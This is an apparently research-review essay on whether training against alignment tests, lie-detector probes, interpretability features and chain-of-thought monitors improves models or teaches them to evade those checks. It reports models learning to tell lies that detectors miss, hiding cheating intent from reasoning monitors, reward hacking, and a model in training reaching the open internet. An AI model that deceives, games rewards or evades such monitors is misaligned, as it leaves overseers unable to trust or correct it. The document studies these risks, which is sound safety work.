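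Breaking even on reliability can still save a lot of money. If the ratio is 1.5 because 90% of aligned models and 60% of misaligned ones pass, then 72% of all models pass, and the developer needs about 1.4 runs per pass instead of 5.6. If she can afford only one run and has to release whatever it produces, she is also better off, because that model has a 40% chance of being aligned instead of 10%.

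Whether a penalty can raise the base rate depends partly on when the developer applies it. Early in training, a model may be too weak to fake a test that a more capable one would easily circumvent. If a model's aims become harder to change as training goes on, pushing it towards good behaviour early could have a lasting effect, even if the test is useless by the end. MacDermott's assumption that passing and failing misaligned models lie close together does not rule this out, because it describes the finished models and does not specify which of them training would have reached.

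The size of the penalty also matters. If misaligned models that fail the test have a loss 10 units lower on the rest of the training objective than misaligned models that pass, a penalty of 1 unit for failing will change little. If the two losses are almost equal, even a small penalty could lead training to produce a misaligned model that the test misses instead of one it would detect.

Training on a bad test can also lower the base rate of aligned models. If a developer rewarded a model for confessing to few mistakes, a mostly honest model with small faults would lose reward for admitting them, while a dishonest one could deny everything. If misaligned models become more likely to pass than aligned ones, the likelihood ratio falls below 1, and choosing a model because it passed makes it more likely that the chosen model is misaligned.

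The reply also recommends using a good test on cheap trial runs to find and drop bad training ideas. This improves the base rate for the expensive run. It also addresses the problem that ideas fail together, because the developer learns from each failure instead of drawing again from the same list. But because she is using the test results to choose training ideas, she should expect the test to be somewhat less informative about the final model.

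The figures of 40% and 1.5 are invented, as are MacDermott's. The formula shows what developers would have to measure to choose between the two methods, but they can't count the aligned models in a batch without a better test than the one they are deciding how to use.

### What happened when researchers knew the true score

Reward models allow a more direct comparison, because the gold-standard model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* supplies a known true score. This model had 6 billion parameters, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton had it choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices in the rest.

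They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy in two ways that roughly match the exam and the penalty. In *best-of-n sampling*, the model writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the proxy score is the reward.

To compare the results, Gao and colleagues measured how far each method had moved the distribution of answers away from the starting model's. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the KL penalty, and took its square root, *d*. For best-of-*n* the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives about 5.9. The gold score *R*, measured from the starting model's average, followed these curves:

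$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

α and β depend on the method and the proxy. In both formulas, the α term describes an initial gain that the β term eventually reverses. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to the starting model's score at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula from data with *n* up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions with *n* up to 60,000.

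So selection did not prevent over-optimisation. Picking the answer with the highest proxy score out of *n* improved the true score at first, then made it worse as *n* grew, even though nobody had trained the model on the proxy. This does not necessarily contradict MacDermott, because his exam has a fixed pass mark and best-of-*n* does not.

Suppose, for example, that the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy scores these answers correctly, but each answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a trick, with a true quality of −2 and a proxy score of 10. If a developer generates 10 answers and picks the one the proxy scores highest, its average quality will be about 1.5. With 100 answers the average rises to 2.1. With 1,000 answers it falls to −0.1, because there is a 63% chance that at least one is a trick, and the developer will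 always pick a trick if there is one.

If she instead accepts the first answer that scores above 1, only about 0.6% of the answers she accepts will be tricks, however many she rejects first. Bayes' rule applies in both cases, but when she takes the maximum, a larger *n* pushes her towards extreme scores, where the proxy is least reliable. A lab that trains many models and releases the one with the best alignment score is closer to best-of-*n* than to MacDermott's exam.

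Reinforcement learning on the proxy also raised the gold score before lowering it. This is evidence against a general version of MacDermott's claim about penalties, because training on an imperfect check produced real improvement. At equal proxy scores, reinforcement learning initially had a larger gap between proxy and gold than best-of-*n* did, but it eventually reached a higher peak gold score. These proxies were evidently not trivial to circumvent, since for a while the easiest way to score higher was to write a better answer.

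Gao and colleagues attribute the pattern to two kinds of error. If the proxy is the true quality plus random noise, part of any high score is luck. When the noise varies as much as the quality does and both follow bell curves, an answer that scores 2 points above average is truly about 1 point above it. Such noise makes true quality rise more slowly than the proxy score, but never makes it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

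Larger proxies and more comparison data both reduced over-optimisation. In this set-up, however, a KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, and its effect on that score was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also calculated that covering the distance *d* in *k* equal stages, with a new proxy trained for each, would raise the final gold score by β*d* ln *k*, assuming that α and β stay the same in every stage. New proxies would help with answers that had become unfamiliar to the old one, but wouldn't remove the losses due to noise.

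The experiment is limited as evidence about alignment because Gao and colleagues thought its models, which came from the GPT-3 family, were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warn that the curves may not hold for models that can. The gold model also stands in for human judgement, so the results don't measure any difference between what people approve of and what they want.

### Later work on over-optimisation

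Developers can train on preferences without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), for instance, they adjust the policy itself to favour the preferred answer in each pair. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that such methods over-optimise too. With GPT-4's preferences as the true score, the results fitted the reinforcement-learning formula well. Removing the separate reward model therefore doesn't remove over-optimisation, because the preference data is still a proxy.

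More recent work asks how far a developer can safely optimise with a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the true gain in a simplified model where the quality of answers follows a bell curve:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

σ is the spread in true quality, *K* is the divergence the developer allows, *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and *p* is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt. While *K* is the smaller of the two quantities, allowing more optimisation can increase the gain. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise the limit and may exploit the proxy's errors.

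The limit rises very slowly with more data. If 1 + 2*pM* is 1,000, the useful divergence is about its logarithm, 6.9, which corresponds to choosing the best of roughly 2,700 answers. Doubling the limit would require quadrupling the logarithm, which means raising 1 + 2*pM* from a thousand to a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of more data using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They increased the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-*n* reached, with *n* up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, log *M* explained 99.0%, and the square root of *M* explained 80.3%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that returns from more comparisons diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

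Aouad and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced best-of-*n* with the ideal policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so selection and training look very similar in theory. But they calculated this policy from stored answers instead of training a model, so they could only give more weight to answers that the starting model had already produced. Ordinary training changes the model at every step and can reach answers that the starting model would almost never give. This is one reason to trust a check less after training on it than after using it for a modest amount of selection.

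*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, likewise warns that larger values of *n* may worsen reward hacking. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the same problem in robotics, in models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. As the number of candidate actions grew, selection increasingly favoured those with over-optimistic scores.

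The researchers then fixed the number of candidates at 75 and chose among them at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always taking the top-scoring one. This helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error. Developers can also combine several reward models, but *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that this reduces reward hacking without eliminating it and can be too expensive for practical use.

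### Whether to train against detectors at all

The debate about alignment tests concerns detectors of misbehaviour, which might examine a model's outputs, its written reasoning or its internal activity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write about AI alignment, argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly improves a model's thoughts and partly makes the bad ones harder to detect. He concluded that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In the odds formula, the first effect raises the base rate and the second lowers the likelihood ratio. Yudkowsky doesn't estimate either effect, but he clearly expects the second to be more dangerous.

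Mowshowitz turns this into a rule that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on how the model produced it or on any technique they use to examine that process. He argues that developers rely on these techniques to discover misbehaviour, and that training on them would destroy that ability where it is most needed. He cites an OpenAI experiment in which a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat.

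The alignment researcher John Wentworth rejects even the exception for outputs. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, he considers reinforcement learning from human feedback a uniquely terrible alignment technique. His reason resembles Bowkis and colleagues' reason for distrusting human approval, which is that the faults left after training are the ones people miss. He would prefer to understand a model's internal concepts well enough to write the intended goal directly into the model. That would avoid training on proxies, but nobody can do it yet, and Wentworth puts the chance of a good outcome from AI below 50%.

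*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* defends some training on proxies. It points out that current methods already do this when they reward answers that a human or AI judge likes, and claims that the resulting models are mostly helpful and honest, despite exceptions such as cheating on coding tasks. Neel Nanda makes a related argument about training on internal features. The essay predicts that a second proxy will reveal most of the faults that remain after training on the first. Wentworth expects the opposite, at least for the faults that matter most. The good behaviour of current models is only limited evidence for either view, because a fault that evades every available proxy would have gone unnoticed.

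The essay recommends using some of the available detectors in training and keeping others for evaluation. It also suggests alternatives to simply penalising the behaviour a detector catches. For example, a judge model could describe the misbehaviour in general terms, and the developer could then train the misbehaving model on a principle that covers all behaviour of that kind, including versions the detector would miss. Some methods need no detector. In *inoculation prompting*, developers ask for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, so that the model associates it with the request and is less likely to adopt it generally.

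Bronson Schoen, who commented on Nanda's argument, thinks a held-out detector is indispensable because without one a developer can't tell whether training has removed the misbehaviour or hidden it. He also worries that labs tend to adopt a useful training method unless someone has already shown that it leads to concealment. He thinks they should first have to show that it doesn't. The essay also describes held-out tests as valuable, but accepts evaluation tests that are more closely related to the training ones if this lets developers train out much more bad behaviour.

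Training on one test and saving the other for the end could be worthwhile if the training does little to weaken the saved test. Suppose the developer has a base rate of 10% and two independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 9. If she saves both for the end, a model that passes both is 90% likely to be aligned, and she needs about 11 runs per pass. If she instead trains on one, the base rate might rise to 40%, but that test becomes useless as a measure. As long as the other test is unaffected, a model that passes it is 86% likely to be aligned, and she needs only 2.4 runs per pass. But if the training also teaches models to fool the saved test, so that its likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 3, a model that passes is only 67% likely to be aligned.

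### Measuring the damage to other detectors

A commenter on the essay proposed an experiment to measure this directly using Anthropic's *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 language models, each fine-tuned to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Researchers would gather several methods of detecting these behaviours and train against one of them. They would then measure how much less often the model showed the behaviour, and how much worse the other methods had become at detecting it when it still occurred. The first measurement corresponds to the change in the base rate and the second to the likelihood ratios of the held-out tests.

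The benchmark suits this purpose because the researchers planted the hidden behaviours and know which model has which. Anthropic has already used it to compare 13 sets of auditing tools. The most effective set used a second model to write varied prompts for the model under investigation, while tools that examine a model's internals helped mainly with the easier cases. A natural first test would therefore be to train against an internal detector and audit with prompts, since the two methods are likely to fail in different ways.

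Part of the answer is already known for probes, small classifiers that read a property off a model's internal activations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that a model trained against a fixed probe could learn to pass it while still complying with harmful requests, but that newly trained probes could still detect the harmfulness. The new probes are similar to the old one, so the fact that they still work is a good sign for less similar detectors. The full experiment would show whether this also holds for behaviours that a model has learned to conceal.

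## Lie detectors and internal features used as training signals

Researchers have used lie detectors that read a model's internal activations as a training signal, on tasks where they knew which answers were lies. In some runs the model became more honest. In others it lied in most of its answers and the detector missed nearly all the lies, much as one would expect from MacDermott's argument about imperfect tests. Which result occurred depended on a few settings that the developer controls.

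### Fitting a probe and setting its threshold

When a language model reads text, each layer of the network represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. These can contain information that the model's answer doesn't reveal, including whether the answer is false. To fit a probe that reads this information, researchers collect responses they know to be truthful or deceptive and run each one through the model. They save the activations *h* from a middle layer at the last token of the response. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then finds weights *w* and a constant *b* that bring

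$$f(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

close to 1 for the deceptive responses and close to 0 for the truthful ones. The language model itself does not change.

The developer also chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every response that scores above it. The *true positive rate* is the share of lies that it flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of truthful responses that it flags. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a detector for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured both rates at several thresholds. At one threshold, the detector would flag about 910 of 1,000 lies and 10 of 1,000 truthful responses. At a stricter threshold, it would flag about 680 lies and one truthful response. To flag more than 990 lies, it would also have to flag over 100 truthful responses.

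A reader of *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary of the same research, pointed out that a high true positive rate is not enough to make a detector good, because a detector that flags everything catches every lie. The researchers replied that they had used the same detector throughout and changed only its threshold. They also said that the true and false positive rates are what a developer needs to know, since the budget for reviewing flagged responses limits how many false positives the developer can handle.

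### Training on labels from a lie detector

Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, designed SOLiD (scalable oversight via lie detectors) for developers with two groups of labellers. The cheap labellers prefer a lie to the truth when they don't notice it is a lie. The experts notice, but they cost too much to judge every response. The developer pays the experts to label a small set of responses and fits a detector to those labels. The developer then runs the detector on the remaining responses, sending those it flags to the experts and the rest to the cheap labellers, and trains the model on the combined preferences.

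Having experts review only the responses that a lie detector flags saves the most money when lies are rare. Suppose one response in twenty is a lie, and the detector catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of truthful responses. The experts then review about 5% of all responses and see 80% of the lies. If they reviewed a random 5% instead, they would see about 5% of the lies.

To test the method, Cundy and Gleave used commercial language models to write DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 examples. Each example contains several facts given to an AI assistant, a user's question, and one truthful and one deceptive response. In one example, a company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened with an app's recommendations. The assistant has a record of a fault that showed unsuitable material to children. The truthful response reports the fault, and the deceptive one denies that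 anything happened. A response counts as deceptive only if it directly contradicts the facts.

The researchers fitted the detector on 5% of the examples and kept these out of the rest of the training. They simulated the labellers by giving each response a reward *R*: 2 for a lie that the detector missed, 1 for a truthful response and −1 for a lie that it flagged. The chance that the labellers preferred the lie in a pair was

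$$P(\text{lie preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}} + e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}$$

which is about 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a flagged one.

If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, a model that can't tell which lies will pass earns 2 − 3*t* on average by lying. This is less than the 1 it would earn for telling the truth when *t* exceeds one third. But a model that can tell which lies will pass always earns more by telling those lies. The method therefore still rewards deception, and Cundy and Gleave wanted to find out whether models would learn to exploit this during training.

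Models trained with the GRPO algorithm lied in more than 85% of their responses when the detector caught 60% to 70% of lies. These detection rates are about twice the level at which indiscriminate lying stops increasing reward, so the models must have learned to favour lies that the detector missed. When the detector caught more than 80%, the models lied less than 25% of the time, and in one run with a 95% detection rate they lied 8% of the time.

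*Avoiding AI Deception* also trained models with DPO, which needs no separate reward model. These models lied in under 25% of their responses at realistic detection rates, and in no more than 65% even with the least sensitive detectors. On average, they lied half as often as the GRPO models. But the original Llama model already lied in about 22% of its responses on this dataset, so a rate just under 25% shows that training did little harm but doesn't show that it made the model honest.

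### Exploration, detector accuracy and the KL penalty

The model explores more with GRPO than with DPO. With GRPO, it writes eight responses to each question, and if some of its lies score higher than others, training reinforces those. DPO is *off-policy*, meaning that the model learns from responses it did not write during training. Each question has only one truthful and one deceptive response, so the model has little opportunity to learn what lets a lie get past the detector.

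A model that lied as often as the labellers preferred lies would lie 12% of the time with a perfect detector, about 30% with a detector that catches 70% of lies, and 73% with no detector. DPO's results were much closer to these rates than GRPO's were. Models trained with DPO apparently learned how often the labellers preferred lies overall, but not how to tailor their lies to the detector.

Detector accuracy matters because the reward model learns from the lies the detector missed. In a dataset with 60,000 lies, a 60% detection rate leaves 24,000 undetected, while a 95% rate leaves 3,000. The detector needs to catch more lies when the reward model learns more from each example. When Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on the exact reward values instead of the labellers' noisy choices, the policy became honest only with a more sensitive detector.

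The shortage of examples is probably not the whole explanation. When the detection rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that the improved reward model recognised rose from about 35% to 55%. Over the same range, the policy's deception rate rose from about 25% to about 90%. Cundy and Gleave do not know why such a modest change in the reward model affects the policy so much.

The KL penalty determined how deceptive the policy became when the detector was only moderately sensitive. With a 68% detection rate, increasing the penalty's weight β from 0 to 0.5 reduced the deception rate from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. With a 91% detection rate, β made much less difference. The penalty worked because it kept the policy close to a fine-tuned starting model that rarely lied. If the starting model had been deceptive, the penalty would have helped preserve its deception.

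Even in the worst runs, the detector remained partly useful. After training with a detector that caught 57% of lies, one model lied in 93% of its responses, and nearly all of those lies scored below the detector's threshold. But many still scored well above typical truthful responses, so a lower threshold would have caught them, though with more false positives. Cundy and Gleave recommend that developers use only detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, prefer off-policy methods, keep the trained model close to a trusted, honest one, and keep a held-out monitor.

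### Deception rates in larger models

Cundy and Gleave found no clear effect of model size, but their largest trained model had only 8 billion parameters. They expected size to matter in two opposite ways. Detectors work better on larger models, whose activations separate lies from truths more cleanly. But larger reward models need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to five Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. The researchers adjusted the KL penalty during each run so that every policy ended up at about the same distance from its starting model. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of responses in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest.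 To compare runs fairly, they counted a lie as undetected if the detector's score for it was below 0.999, whatever threshold they had used in training. This cutoff is high, so some of the 14% would still have triggered the detector at the training threshold.

The downward trend in the Llama models was robust when the detector caught at least 80% of lies. In the Qwen models it was clear at 90% and 99% but not at 70% or below. The team could do only a few runs with the 405-billion-parameter model, so the 14% figure is less certain than the downward trend.

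Part of the fall from 34% to 14% came from the starting models, not just better detection. The larger models lied less before reinforcement learning began, and the KL penalty kept them close to that starting point. But at detection rates of up to 80%, larger reward models were also better at scoring undetected lies above honest responses, which pushes the policy towards deception. In a statistical analysis, the starting model's honesty and the reward model's preference for undetected lies usually had similar effects on the final deception rate. A large model that began by lying often might therefore not follow the trend.

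Detectors that caught at least 90% of lies reduced the larger models' undetected deception below its level at the start of reinforcement learning, even though the simulated cheap labellers preferred lies. New probes fitted to the trained models' activations gave about the same rates of undetected deception as the original probes. At least in these runs, training on the detector had not hidden a large number of lies from probes of this kind.

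The researchers also tested SOLiD-Defer, a version that uses experts only to label the detector's training set. It gives every flagged response the reward for a detected lie, even if the response was truthful. With 60,000 lies, 60,000 truthful responses, an 80% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, this saves 48,600 expert judgements. The larger study found no statistically significant increase in deception at very high detection rates, although Cundy and Gleave's early trials had suggested that deception might rise again there as false positives became common. Once the detector caught at least 90% of lies, both versions had undetected deception rates of roughly 10% to 20%.

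### Detectors trained on different data

These results depend on labelled lies from the same source as the training data. For a real task, a developer may have to use a detector trained on other data. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore fitted detectors on two other datasets and applied them to DolusChat. One was MASK, which puts a model under various pressures to state falsehoods, and the other was a list of simple true and false statements.

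The borrowed detectors led to about as much undetected deception as the original one, but they flagged many more truthful responses. At a 90% detection rate, the DolusChat detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of truthful responses from Llama, while the MASK detector flagged 3.7% and the detector trained on simple facts flagged 14%. For Qwen, the false positive rate rose from 1.9% with the DolusChat detector to between 43% and 67% with the MASK detector. With 60,000 truthful responses, that would raise the number of unnecessary expert reviews from about 1,100 to between 26,000 and 40,000, which removes most of the reason for using the method.

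The experiment also made the developer's job easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers could choose a threshold that caught exactly 90% of DolusChat's lies. A developer without labelled lies from the new task would not know where to set that threshold.

A similar problem arose when the detector was trained on text written by other models while the policy trained on its own responses. At high detection rates, the detector then flagged more than half of the 8-billion-parameter model's truthful responses. Training the detector on the model's own responses reduced the problem. Whitehouse and colleagues found the same with mathematical graders, which improved a policy only when they were trained on that policy's answers.

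FAR.AI's experiments are also simpler than real preference training. The labellers are simulated, and each comparison pairs a lie with a truthful response. Anyone who reads the conversation can spot the lie, so a judge model could replace the detector without using activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues want to test cases where the evidence of deception is not in the text, since probes should be most useful there.

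### Probes as the reward

In SOLiD, the detector affects training only through the labels, but a developer can also put a probe's score directly into the reward. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) studied this on coding tasks where models tend to cheat. It found that penalising what a deception probe detects can produce honest models if both that penalty and the KL penalty are strong enough, but that honesty is not assured otherwise.

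Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, has used probes as rewards to reduce *hallucinations*, the false claims that language models present as fact. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. A typical answer contains about 65 checkable claims. Checking them all with a web search at every step of training would be very expensive, so the researchers wanted to use probes instead.

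They first had a much stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, find the claims in Gemma's answers and check each one twice on the web. This produced labels for about five million claims, of which 23% were unsupported. They then asked Gemma to deal with the unsupported claims and had Gemini grade the results. With these labels they trained four probes, which are small neural networks and somewhat more complex than logistic regression. The probes have different jobs during training:

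1. Gemma writes an answer, and the *localisation probe* finds the stretches of text that make a checkable claim, such as a name or a date.
2. The *classification probe* estimates the probability that each claim is false. If this is at least 0.7, the claim may go on to the next step.
3. In a separate conversation, Gemma sees the flagged claim and decides whether to maintain, correct or retract it. It writes 32 versions of a short passage that carries out its decision.
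4. One of two *reward probes* scores each passage. The correction probe estimates the probability that a correction fixes the error without adding a new one. The retraction probe estimates the probability that Gemma has withdrawn the right part of the claim.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring passages more likely.

The original Gemma model also judges whether each passage is readable and specific, and passages that fail get little or no reward. Good retractions are easier to write than good corrections, so the researchers capped the reward for retractions at 0.65 and steered the model towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

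During training, a frozen copy of the original Gemma model reads the passage that the policy (the model being trained) has written, and the probes read the frozen copy's activations rather than the policy's. The policy can therefore raise its score only by writing different text, not by changing how it represents falsehoods internally. The frozen copy and its probes are similar to an ordinary reward model, which also assigns a fixed score to a given piece of text. The policy could still over-optimise by finding text that the probes overrate.

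The main result is a 58% fall in hallucinations. For each flagged claim, the method writes several candidate passages (32 in this test) and uses the reward probes to choose among them. The table below shows how the average number of false claims per answer changed, based on the paper's detailed results.

| | False claims per answer | Share of the original number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
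| Trained model without corrections | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Trained model with corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After subtracting the claims it corrected or retracted | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the 10 points come from the model making fewer false claims on its own. The 35 points come from Gemma making fewer false claims when it has its earlier corrections in context as it continues the answer. The last 13 points are the false claims it repaired, minus the true ones it wrongly changed. Using the same monitoring probes and inserted corrections with the original model reduced hallucinations by about 31%, so more than half of the headline figure is available without training on the probes.

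Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search to compute rewards for the first 300 training steps would have cost $344,064. Using probes cost $3,818, about one ninetieth as much. These figures cover only scoring during training. Gemini first had to label the claims and more than 600,000 attempted repairs so that the probes could learn from them. A developer who reuses the probes can spread the labeling cost over several runs.

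On this task, the probes also picked up information in Gemma's activations that the model could not express when asked. The researchers had the untrained model write 256 passages for each flagged claim, then selected among them using either the reward probes or Gemma's own grades from 1 to 10. The passages selected by the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those selected by Gemma's grades.

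### How accurate the probes were after training

The two monitoring probes in Goodfire's experiment detected false claims about as well after training as before. Reading each model's own activations, they detected 62% of the original model's false claims and 61% of the trained model's. After training, 88% of the claims they flagged were false. However, training had not rewarded the model for avoiding these probes, so their accuracy is only indirect evidence about whether probes stay accurate when they supply the reward.

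Training on the reward probes still improved the property they were meant to measure. The best evidence is that Gemini's grades improved along with the probes' scores. Before training, Gemma successfully corrected or retracted 17% of the false claims that the monitor caught. After training, it did so for 52%, with a single passage and no help from the probes. Using the reward probes to choose among 32 passages worked equally well with the frozen model's activations and the trained model's, although this is reported for a single training run. A developer could therefore use the trained model's own activations instead of running the frozen copy alongside it.

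Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final results, so the grades would not reveal a mistake Gemini makes consistently. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to guard against this. They also ruled out that the trained model had simply become vaguer, since it made almost exactly as many checkable claims as the original.

The detailed results show one clear fault, which is that the trained model almost never stood by a true claim when the monitor wrongly flagged it. The original model did so 37% of the time. Training probably caused this because the reward was zero whenever the model maintained a flagged claim, even a true one. The trained model gave up a true claim this way about once per answer, and the 58% figure already counts these as losses. Accurate reward probes could not have prevented the fault, because the researchers used them only to score corrections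 and retractions.

The researchers conclude that learning the task was easier for Gemma than evading the probes, but warn that this could change with more optimisation. The experiment ran for 360 steps, with a KL penalty and with extra judges to keep the text natural, so it does not show how well the probes would work under much heavier training.

### Whether to leave internals out of training

Goodfire's *Intentional Design*, an essay from the same month, compares training a model to buying an extremely expensive lottery ticket. It proposes using *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside neural networks, to guide training. Critics objected that this broke Mowshowitz's rule against training on the techniques used to examine a model. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, for example, warns that optimising against an interpretability technique eventually degrades it.

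Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, disagrees with a general ban. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he argues that all training optimises a proxy for what developers want. Developers already accept this when they reward a model's answers, and he sees no fundamental reason to treat internals differently before anyone has measured the effects. Internals could also help with goals that are hard to specify from behaviour alone, such as getting a model to behave well for the right reasons and not only because it recognises that someone is watching.

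Nanda also argues that a probe does not have to withstand every possible attack. Training tends to reinforce whatever raises the score most easily, so if the wanted behaviour is easy to learn, a probe can work as long as evading it is harder. On this view, Goodfire's probes worked because Gemma could improve its score by writing better corrections. The argument is less reassuring when the wanted behaviour reduces the reward, as telling the truth did with the simulated labellers. Training a model to be honest then requires a detector that is difficult to evade, and models trained with GRPO became deceptive when the detector missed too many lies.

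Bronson Schoen objects that a model's internals are the last check developers have for misbehaviour. If they train on the model's answers, they can still look for misbehaviour in its written reasoning, and if they train on the reasoning, they can still examine the activations that produced it. But if they train on the activations and the signs of misbehaviour disappear, they have no further check to fall back on.

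Nanda replies that internals provide more than one check, so one type of probe could stop working while another type, or a probe for a different concept, still works. He also questions how much there is to lose, because he does not yet trust any lie detector and considers the use of interpretability in safety assessments experimental. A participant in the discussion adds that a reward model is much like a probe on a network's last layer. Developers have used reward models for years without any obvious damage to interpretability.

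Nanda thinks it matters how a developer uses a probe in training. The most direct method adds the probe's score to the loss, and training then calculates exactly which changes to the activations would lower the loss. Nanda is less worried about using the score as a reward, which gives the model less information about the probe. Another commenter expects rewards to be the riskier method, because what a model learns through reinforcement learning might help it evade many probes instead of one.

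Nanda is most concerned about refitting a probe regularly during training, for example every 100 steps. In mathematics, *RL Tango* worked better when the verifier kept learning alongside the generator, and a refitted probe would probably also be a better reward in the short term. But *RL Tango*'s verifier learns to evaluate solutions that anyone can inspect, while a probe depends on how the model represents a concept internally. Each round of refitting and further training adds pressure on the model to represent the concept in a way that no such probe can detect. If the developer keeps the probe frozen, they can probably still fit a new one after training.

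The available results mostly support Nanda's view of frozen probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted new probes after training and found about as much undetected deception as before, Goodfire's monitor lost almost none of its accuracy, and in an earlier experiment new probes could detect harmfulness after a model had trained against an old one. In all three cases the researchers were looking for something they could confirm independently, such as a false date or a contradicted fact.

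The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes tests of four lie detectors on 31 models that had instructions or incentives to lie. All four worked better on more capable models. But the detectors that use activations or word probabilities were much less accurate on 13 models that researchers had trained to hold hidden beliefs. A developer can't rely on such a detector as a final check on hidden aims, and has even less reason to use it as a reward in training.

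Anthropic describes honesty training and lie detection as closely related objectives. An honest model could report which of the original model's answers were lies, and a good lie detector, if robust enough to train against, could supply the reward for training an honest model. But even a reliable detector would miss some deception, because it scores only what a model asserts, and Anthropic points out that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

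## Reasoning text that developers try to keep out of the reward

Many recent models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and a second model can read this chain of thought for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI and Anthropic both use such monitors but try to keep the reasoning from affecting the reward. In 2026 both companies disclosed that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning during training. These accidents give some evidence about how much a small amount of training on a check damages that check.

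### Why developers read the reasoning

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain why the reasoning text should be informative. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through the text the model writes. A long enough series of steps therefore has to store intermediate results in the text. People can usually follow this text because the model learned to write from human language. On easier tasks, a model often writes out its plan even though it could work out the answer without doing so. This habit is less dependable because training could remove it without making the model worse at the task.

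Ordinary reinforcement learning scores only the final answer, so a model can learn to give answers that look honest while still writing in its reasoning that it plans to cheat.

However, the reasoning is an incomplete record. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers put hints into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* sets a more modest standard than completeness, defining monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model is deceiving someone.

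OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes the experiment that Mowshowitz cites for his rule. Including a reasoning monitor in the reward suppressed some misbehaviour, but could also teach the model to hide its intent. OpenAI advised developers not to put strong pressure on the reasoning.

Outside the reward, the same monitor flagged two kinds of cheating that affected nearly all of the training environments, and the team fixed the bugs that allowed them. OpenAI now monitors all its most advanced training runs, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When a model in training reached the open internet in September 2026, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. A monitor used this way affects training only through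 people who investigate what went wrong.

In March 2026 Korbak and Carroll restated OpenAI's commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models. OpenAI says it does not show the reasoning to automated graders.

### OpenAI's accidental experiment

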